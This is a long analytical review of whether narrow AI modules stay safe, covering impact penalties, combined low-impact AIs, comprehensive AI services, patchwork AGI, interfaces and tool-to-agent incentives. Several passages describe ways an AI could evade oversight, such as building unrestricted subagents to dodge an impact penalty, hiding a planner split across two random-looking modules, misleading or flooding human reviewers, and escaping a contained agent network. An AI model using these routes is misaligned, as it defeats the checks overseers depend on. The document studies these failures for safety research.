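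He also noticed that A doesn't need a subagent. The penalty depends on what A could do in future, so A can reduce it by restricting itself. In a version of the world where A can walk to the red button, A could make itself unable to turn while walking. It could then walk past the button without gaining the ability to step onto it.

In his reply to *Appendix*, Turner, who had proposed the penalty with two colleagues, said the example showed the main open challenge in impact measurement, because an agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual power. He still thought a robust definition of an agent's own power was possible.

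Readers proposed several repairs. One reader considered removing the comparison with doing nothing, but saw that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. He thought the penalty fails because it can't distinguish subagents from people. He expected a robust measure to need detailed information about its environment, just as we consider a boy's age and much else before deciding who is responsible for a vase he broke. Turner disagreed, arguing that simple measures already work in complex environments and that responsibility is a distraction.

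Another reader suggested comparing each new state of the world with the one just before it. Armstrong answered that this would distort goals whose value changes over time, and that A could still build SA.

A more useful repair is to look several turns ahead and calculate what would happen if A followed a fixed policy. SA can get around this by behaving well only while A follows that policy, if A never actually does. But if the policy is to do nothing, the imagined case and the real one are the same, so SA can't behave differently between them. This preserves the restriction on changing things but doesn't prevent gains in power.

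These examples are counterexamples to a definition and don't show that a trained agent would find the trick. They also give A convenient parts and the skill to program a robot, which a simple parser lacks. But the attainable utility penalty had seemed closer to a limit on power than the other impact penalties, and a capable module could obey it perfectly while releasing something with no such limit.

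### Low impacts that add up to a high one

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed combining limited AIs to do useful work. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and people want to aim a laser at it. A single low-impact AI would not help, since saving the Earth is a very large impact. The people therefore split the job between two AIs, with Alice calculating the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate.

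Alice cares only about worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds nobody supplies the correct y-coordinate, so the laser misses and her correct x-coordinate has very little effect. She can therefore provide it and still count as low impact. Bob reasons the same way about worlds where Alice is off. But both are almost certainly on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

Suppose each coordinate has 1,000 possible values, and a random device supplies one if the AI responsible for it is off.

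| AIs switched on | Chance that the laser hits |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000001 |
| Alice only | 0.001 |
| Bob only | 0.001 |
| Both | 1 |

Each AI alone raises the chance of a hit by about 0.001, so their separate impacts add up to about 0.002. Their joint impact is almost 1, about 500 times as much. This gap is helpful when people have chosen the task and divided it up themselves. But the table would be the same if the laser were pointing at a city, so limiting each part's impact does not usefully limit the impact of the whole.

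The scheme also depends on Alice and Bob knowing very little. If they were robots that could move around and see each other, each would have to act as though the other were off while watching it work. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that the robots would invent complicated explanations for what they saw and behave unpredictably. Armstrong and Levinstein considered having each AI work out a general concept of low impact for worlds where the other is off, and then apply it everywhere. But a rule such as "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on" has low impact whenever Bob is off, and they found no easy way to exclude such rules.

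Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that a series of AIs could have a large impact together even if each has a low impact alone. They propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. Presumably this removes any reason for the AIs to work together, but it doesn't stop their effects from accumulating. Suppose a thousand AIs each warm a river by 0.01 degrees. Each compares the river with how it would have been without that AI and finds a tiny change, but together they warm it by ten degrees. Indifference could even make this worse, since no AI would hold back because of the warming the others had caused. They call their proposal a patch, and say that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may be before it is safe.

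### Testing modules one at a time

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, formalizes the problem simply. He starts with a set of abilities and a list of rules by which certain abilities together produce another. To find out what a system can do, he takes the abilities it has and keeps adding those the rules produce until no new ones appear. Suppose the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f, a forbidden ability. A system with only u₁ never reaches f, and neither does one with only u₂, but the two systems reach it in one step when they are connected.

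Spera deliberately made the example as small as possible, and he acknowledges that security researchers have studied similar combinations of permissions for decades. He also examined 900 recorded runs from public tests in which AI systems used several tools, and found joint requirements of this kind in 42.6% of them, so they seem to be a normal part of useful work. A computer can quickly find everything that a set of abilities leads to if all the rules are written down, but nobody has such a list for AI modules.

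A dishonest designer could exploit this, and in Armstrong's scenario the designer is an AI that people can't read. Suppose it wants to smuggle out a general planner of 3,000,000 bits. It puts a random string of the same length in one module. In another module it puts a second string, with a 1 wherever the planner differs from the random string and a 0 wherever they agree. Either string alone is noise and doesn't help anyone build a general intelligence, so both modules could meet Armstrong's requirement that a module be a poor starting point for an AI with the opposite goal. But a very short program can recover the planner from the two strings together.

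Drexler's requirement that modules be short would help here, because no parser needs three million random bits. Without that requirement, people would have to test the modules in combination. Twenty modules can form 1,048,555 different groups of two or more, and each group can be wired together in many ways.

### From specialists to comprehensive services

People also have legitimate reasons to combine modules because, as Drexler wrote in 2015, a narrow specialist usually solves only part of a problem. His examples of broad ability built from specialized parts were engineering teams, market economies, and the brain's separate areas for vision, hearing and movement. In the same report, he warned that combined specialists could have "emergent and effectively unconstrained superintelligent capabilities".

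Drexler's plan for an engineering system shows how much specialized modules could do together. One module discusses the user's needs in words and sketches, and another turns the request into a formal physical description. Further modules generate designs, test them in simulation and store the best ones in a catalogue. The modules that talk to people do none of the engineering. Drexler treats breaking a task into smaller tasks as another specialty, but a module that could do this for any task would already have much of what a general intelligence needs.

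*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) develops the idea into a model called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). A service performs a task for users or for other services. Drexler's main example is translation. A translator might benefit from superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but each job is still to turn one text into another. The services are comprehensive because they include developing new services. When no existing service can do a task, the system can train a new one or combine several existing ones.

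The collection is therefore generally intelligent even if none of its parts is, as Drexler acknowledges in the report's subtitle, "Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence". His case for safety doesn't require the whole to be narrow. He argues that services with bounded tasks have no use for long-term goals such as gaining resources, and that a system of many services need not behave like a single agent with a goal of its own. This may well be right about some systems, but accepting it means giving up the hope that narrow modules will keep general intelligence from appearing.

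Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the model with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. In *Comments on CAIS*, he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also doubts that every task divides neatly. For example, to write his criticism he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how to divide that work between services.

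Ngo's most relevant objection is that a service that assembles other services to carry out arbitrary new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world. It would probably also need to follow complex plans for a long time. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other modules to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build this service from bounded ones too, in which case their disagreement is about whether it would work well enough.

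Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, summarised Drexler's report in a LessWrong post also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. In the comments, Wei Dai asked why nobody would build a general agent from the available services as soon as they could. Shah thought Drexler would answer that such an agent could do little that the services couldn't already do. Wei Dai found this hard to reconcile with Drexler's long discussion of how to defend the world against such agents.

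Wei Dai also gave an example of how somebody might build such a system. Suppose a planning service writes strategies for people to read. Someone in a hurry removes the part that makes the plans readable and sends them straight to machines that carry them out. If they ask for a cure for cancer, the plan might involve deceiving people or even killing everyone, although the planner only had the bounded task of producing a plan. Shah answered that the dangerous aims would then be in the plan instead of the service, which he felt would be easier to deal with, but he admitted he couldn't really say why. Wei Dai's objection seems strong to me, since connecting the planner directly to the machines is enough to remove the human reader its safety depended on.

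### Patchwork general intelligence

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence may first appear as a patchwork of agents with complementary skills that nobody planned to combine. In their example, one agent has to produce a financial report. It asks a second agent to search for news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write and run code that analyses the trends, and then it combines the results. The group can produce the report even though each agent lacks something that the task requires.

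Shared communication standards make such groups easier to form because they let agents find each other and pass on work. The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduces a better coordinating agent. It might also happen without a coordinator, if agents borrow or buy skills from one another. The group could also hire people for narrow jobs, such as physical work, while the agents set the objectives.

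A patchwork of limited agents could become generally intelligent without anyone noticing. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but a patchwork may have no release date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. These proposals are for a future network, and the paper doesn't show that one is forming. Single models have also improved a great deal since the paper appeared, which makes it less likely that general ability will have to come from a patchwork.

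Small experiments give some idea of where a team's ability comes from. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built teams from Qwen3 language models. A planner divided up each problem and passed the pieces to three helpers, which searched the web, ran code and read files. The helpers couldn't communicate with each other. The table compares a team of 8-billion-parameter models with single models that used the same tools directly. In every case, the planner or single model could reason at length before acting.

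| Test | One 8B model | Team of 8B models | One 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (tasks that need tools) | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| MuSiQue (combining several facts) | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The team roughly matched a single model four times the size of each member, except on the hardest test. The size of the helpers hardly mattered when the planner could reason at length. On GAIA, a planner with 8 billion parameters scored 23.0% with helpers of 1.7 billion and 23.6% with helpers of 32 billion. When the planner couldn't reason at length, the scores were 7.9% and 13.3%. Żywot and colleagues conclude that the planner limits these systems more than the helpers do.

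This result supports Ngo's worry about the overseer. A designer could make every helper small and still have a capable system, as long as the planner was good. But the planner and helpers were all general language models from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that narrow modules can combine into a general system.

Other results suggest that combining models often adds little. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) reports that teams of different models often did no better than their best member. The few teams that did better than a single model were made up entirely of models from one family.

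*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) found that smaller models struggled to create useful specialists and give them clear instructions. In one comparison, splitting the work lowered the score of Ministral-3-14B from 59.3% to 41.1%. The same change raised the score of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, from 73.8% to 77.1%. At least in these systems, having many specialists wasn't enough without a model capable of coordinating them.

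Narrow parts can make up a general system. Every computer that runs a language model is made of logic gates, and a gate can only turn a few bits into another bit. Testing a single gate would not show what the computer can do, because that depends on how the gates are connected and what is in the memory. Connecting the modules is nearly all the work of building a general intelligence when they are as simple as gates, but a much smaller share of it when they can already plan or model the world.

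### What interfaces and restarts can prevent

Since so much depends on the connections, a designer could try to restrict them. Drexler suggests fixed interfaces that accept tasks and return results only in the language of one subject, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications. A theorem prover with such an interface can't send an email or ask another module for help. Shah adds that clear channels let people work out from a service's inputs what information it could have, even if they can't interpret the service itself. The asteroid scheme also needs such interfaces, because it fails as soon as Alice learns that Bob is on.

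A narrow format can still carry harmful content. For example, an engineering specification can describe a computer together with the program it should run. If an interface allows only 1,000 possible answers, each answer carries about ten bits, but 300,000 answers carry about three million, enough for the smuggled planner. A strict interface works best when it also limits the number of messages and is paired with a check on their meaning.

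Restarting a module between tasks clears its memory, but the system can keep memory elsewhere, as in Drexler's catalogue of finished designs. He would store the designs in a compact, general form that makes them easier to reuse on new problems.

Żywot and colleagues used a similar arrangement. All the agents wrote their results to a shared store, which the planner read at each step to work out how far the task had got. The system could carry out a long piece of work without the agents having to remember anything between steps. Shah makes the related point that trained agents might use an external memory to plan even if their weights never change. A restart also doesn't remove a subagent that the module created during an earlier task. To stop a system from accumulating plans, its operators would have to reset or inspect every place where it can leave information, including other computers.

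Tomašev and colleagues propose controls for a whole network of agents. They would keep the network apart from the open internet and financial systems, and check what goes in and out. Inside it, they would separate groups by function, so that an agent that runs code could reach one that holds data only through a monitored gateway. If activity rose suddenly, automatic controls would slow or stop the network. They think a network might be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because overseers can watch the messages between agents more easily than the computation inside a model.

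They also describe a "leakage problem". People value such a network because it can affect the world, but every channel that makes it useful is also a possible way out. Human reviewers can check important actions, but a capable system might mislead them or send more requests than they could read. Narrowing the channels makes the network less useful.

Interfaces and restarts are also part of a module's surroundings. They can keep a set of modules from acting as a general system as long as the operator enforces them. Someone who copies the modules can run them without the gateways, give them a shared memory and connect them to a capable planner.

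## Can narrow modules do demanding work, and would developers keep them narrow?

A module that couldn't do the work people wanted would do little for safety, even if nobody could turn it into a general intelligence, because people would use a more general system instead. Whether they would need one depends on how much of the ability to do a hard task is specific to that task.

### Cars and planes

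In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky doubts that a designer can choose how good a general AI is at each subject. Such an AI has no separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes, so a designer can't build one well and the other badly. Both abilities may come from the same general machinery. He also doubts that designers can limit an AI's ambitions by removing "drive" or "emotion", since an agent that simply picks plans by expected utility may have no such part.

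This argument is about an AI that is already general. It applies to Armstrong's modules only if demanding jobs need general machinery. Nate Soares and Yudkowsky argue that many do. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they discuss a suggestion that a superhumanly persuasive AI could convince politicians to ban dangerous AI development. The AI would only talk, but it would have to work out how people might react to its words and steer them towards an unlikely result, which probably requires it to think at least the thoughts that people can think. They compare relying on its narrowness to training an AI to drive red cars and hoping it can't drive blue ones.

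Soares and Yudkowsky's comparison between driving a red car and driving a blue one assumes part of what they need to show, because both take exactly the same skill, while chess and driving take different skills. They use chess as a contrast themselves. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, was superhuman at chess and entirely narrow, and they think its narrowness is why it changed the economy so little.

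Armstrong's parser seems closer to the persuader than to Deep Blue, since people talk about everything. The same goes for the superintelligent translator in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's work on comprehensive AI services, which would almost certainly need broad knowledge of people and the world to do its narrow job.

### The case for tools

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the main danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre, a physicist, would let developers build systems with one of these properties and, with more care, systems with two. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable but narrow, while a small language model is general but not very capable.

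In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that people would lose surprisingly little by stopping there. Some of the most capable systems, including those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are already much narrower than language models. Physics already has physicists, so it needs better tools for them rather than an artificial physicist. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this a real drawback.

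The physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar case in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). By "tool AI" he means systems that stay under human control and help people with particular goals. He expects them to deliver almost everything that currently excites people about AI, from fewer road deaths to better medicine. But his definition doesn't require systems to be narrow. A general AI would count as a tool if people learned to control it, so his claim is easier to defend than the same claim about narrow systems. Aguirre also allows composite systems that are highly general as a whole, as long as no single part comes close to general intelligence and people keep strict control.

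Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely even less on narrowness. In an essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and focus on keeping capable systems from gaining power. They suggest audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and the security principle of least privilege. That principle gives each part only the access its task requires, so a parser could receive text and return parses but couldn't open a network connection.

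These controls can restrain a general module as well as a narrow one, but copying a module doesn't copy the controls, just as it doesn't copy Drexler's interfaces and restarts. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence also depends partly on AI far surpassing human performance, as it has in chess, in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, and mathematics now looks like a serious counterexample to that expectation.

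### Proteins and prime numbers

Protein-structure prediction is probably the best evidence that narrow modules can do demanding work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, often almost as accurately as experiments determine it. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The network has only about 93 million parameters, and it can't write a sentence or plan an experiment.

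Predicting protein structures suited a narrow system unusually well. Over decades, laboratories had determined well over 100,000 structures and put them in a public database. Every problem had the same form, and a computer could score each prediction against the known answer. People did the parts that needed wider knowledge, such as choosing the problem, designing the network and deciding what to do with its predictions. AlphaFold shows that a very demanding task doesn't always need a general system, at least when people have already turned it into a well-defined prediction problem.

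The most striking success of a general model came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

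Checking this proof didn't need general intelligence. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step by fixed rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is less clear whether finding the proof, which was the hard part, needed general intelligence. Claude, a general language model, found it, but a specialized system might also have succeeded. Mathematics shares some of the advantages of protein folding, because a computer can check every attempt. A computer can also supply endless practice, much as the program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Testing whether the proof needed generality would require giving a system trained only on mathematics the same problem and similar resources.

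The case does weaken one practical reason for building specialist models, since developers evidently don't have to give up breadth to reach the top of a field. A general model also doesn't always need an expert to guide it. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of an unexpectedly fast algorithm for a famous logic problem.

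A designer could still restrict such a model to writing proofs, an idea that Soares and Yudkowsky consider. They object that nobody knows what proof would stop the next developer from building a dangerous AI, since "I am safe to use" isn't a mathematical statement. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs make software safer, but they don't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. The restriction would also apply only to the model's output. Claude models have broken into real computer systems during security tests, so a model that only writes proofs in one setting may be able to do much else in another.

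### Does training in one subject improve others?

If abilities share machinery, training a model in one subject should often improve it in others. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *When Domains Interact* (2026) with Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained separate copies on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, with 5,000 problems for each subject, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The table gives the gain on each test in percentage points.

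| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but only training on puzzles improved its puzzle-solving much. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in its original training, so almost any further training could bring out that ability.

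Some of the gains may come from learning to finish an answer in the right form rather than from better reasoning. The science test, GPQA, offers four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model began at 8–11%, which suggests it often failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics it reached 19.6%, still worse than guessing.

The training method also matters. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models and found that for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other subjects. They then trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone, one by imitating a larger model's worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

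| Test | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

Imitation made the model narrower in some ways, since it became worse at conversation and following instructions. But its planning score rose enormously, and planning is the ability that matters most here. The rise may again be partly due to badly formed answers that lowered the starting score. Even so, a developer who wanted a mathematics module that couldn't plan would have little reason to trust either method.

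The benefits of reinforcement learning also depend on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

They suggest that a model has a library of strategies, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification, which it uses across subjects, and that training changes how often it chooses each one. Performance on a task in another subject then improves if the task needs a strategy that training favoured, and worsens if it needs one that training suppressed. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers from before training with 16 from after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, although 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that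 hadn't appeared in the earlier sample for that question.

This partly supports Yudkowsky's argument. If strategies are shared across subjects, a designer can't easily remove one from planning and keep it for mathematics. But a model can still be much better at one subject than another, because it may use the right strategies in only one of them. A little more training may then be enough to bring out the weaker ability.

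Broader training can also produce a better specialist. *CrossTrace* (2026) describes an earlier project, MegaScience, in which models trained on a mixture of seven scientific disciplines beat comparable models trained on one, and larger models benefited most. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) examines agents instead of question-answering models. In one of its comparisons, training in SciWorld, a simulated science environment, ranks first or joint first for success in three unfamiliar environments, including an online shop and a box-pushing game. The rankings don't show how large the advantage was.

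All of these experiments began with models already trained on a huge range of text, so they show how the effects of training spread through a general model, not whether a network trained on one subject from the start would learn others. Michaud and colleagues' finding that some composite skills needed broader training is more direct evidence, but it comes from tiny networks and an artificial task.

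### What a specialist costs

Small specialised models cost less to run than general models and usually answer faster, but somebody has to build one for each task. Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist costs $2 million to develop and 0.1 cents per use, while a general model is available immediately at 1 cent per use. The specialist saves 0.9 cents per use, so it recovers its development cost after about 222 million uses. A company might therefore build a specialist to filter spam but use a general model for a report it needs once a month.

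Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality, in which each step reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. They point out that large language models have made it relatively easy to build a translation application. Such an application contains a general model instructed to translate, though it may look like a narrow module to its users.

Companies also build specialized models from general ones. *AI drug startup Insilico Medicine launches an AI ‘gym’* (Gordon, 2026) describes a service that trains models such as GPT and Qwen for biology and chemistry. The company doesn't have to teach a new model to read and reason, but the specialized model may keep most of the general model's abilities.

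The largest financial incentive is to replace workers rather than help them. Aguirre notes that the world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, and that companies could capture a significant fraction of it by automating human labour. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* (2026), Tegmark likewise says the biggest profits come from taking the money that went to workers. A narrow module can replace a worker only if the job is narrow too, and most jobs include some tasks that nobody planned for.

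Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to favour well-controlled AI, because a system that makes too many errors is bad for business. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was known for caution and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. But people may not notice that a parser is more general than it needs to be, as they would notice a car crash, since the extra ability might never cause an error and might even prevent some. The market therefore gives a developer little reason to remove it.

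### From tools to agents

Developers also have reasons to let a system act by itself. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern, an independent writer on AI, makes two arguments for expecting them to do so. Gwern uses "tool" for a system that only provides information and leaves every action to people.

The first argument is that human reviewers slow the system down, so its owner gains more by removing them as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part takes 5.4 seconds, but the whole process still takes more than a minute. The person now accounts for about 92% of that time, and removing them would make the process about twelve times faster.

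Gwern's second argument is that the ability to act makes a system better at learning. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how much computing to use on a hard question. It can also choose just to answer questions, so once it has enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should be at least as good as a tool. This seems right in principle, but it doesn't show that most of a system's ability has to come from acting. Language models get much of their ability from predicting fixed text, and developers train them to act independently later.

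For the modules in Armstrong's proposal, the first argument matters more. A parser gains little from choosing its own experiments, but a company may gain a lot by connecting the parser to a planner and removing the person who reads the plans. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies build agents because their users want them.

Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* suggests that a tool's own answers could also push it towards becoming an agent. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and perhaps able to improve itself. The best plan may then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme with that side effect, or could just lead people to consult the tool constantly and always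 follow its advice.

A commenter objected that a tool instructed to do a finite task and stop would have no reason to create an agent that didn't stop. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop restricts the tool's activity, not the contents of the plan. Another objection was that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. That is true, but Google Maps searches only for routes. Armstrong's argument requires a planner that considers plans involving AI systems, including itself, so it is a good reason to be careful with a general planning module but hardly applies to a route finder or a simple parser.

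*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, estimates how much money might be at stake by comparing an economy that uses AI only as narrow tools with one that lets AI agents replace workers and researchers. Across many simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points faster per year on average and ended up about 3.6 times larger. The median difference in growth was smaller, at 2.6 points.

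Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. Sytsma assumes that the number of people limits growth in the tool economy but not in the agent economy, and that the agents are safe and do what people want. The estimate is best read as a measure of how tempted developers would be to build agents if they believed they could solve those safety problems, not as a forecast of what agents would deliver.

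### Other developers

A requirement on one module doesn't bind anyone who builds a different one. Suppose 50 developers can each build a general AI, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year despite an agreement not to. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, even if another developer has built a perfectly narrow parser.

The methods may spread too. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* warns that people could probably use the methods that produce safe AI systems to build misaligned agents, whether or not the safe systems contained tools. A developer who publishes a better way to train a planning module also helps people who have no interest in keeping their planners narrow.

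Advocates of tools therefore rely on rules that cover all developers. Aguirre proposes limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, along with strict liability for harm from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. The limits would be easier to enforce because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Tegmark expects the United States and China to adopt safety standards out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow. Soares and Yudkowsky say a worldwide rule that allowed only proof-writing AIs might work, but that its success would come from the enforcement rather than from the AIs.

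A computing limit doesn't reliably separate narrow models from general ones either. A small general model could stay below it while a large weather model exceeded it. Better training methods would also let developers get more ability from the same amount of computing.

Narrow modules could still make such rules easier to accept. *Satisf-AI*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that if simple systems did most of what people wanted, fewer people would feel a need to build a general one. For example, a film recommendation service may not gain enough from vastly more computing to justify the cost. The essay concedes that this works less well for decision-making, where competition may still reward a more sophisticated agent.
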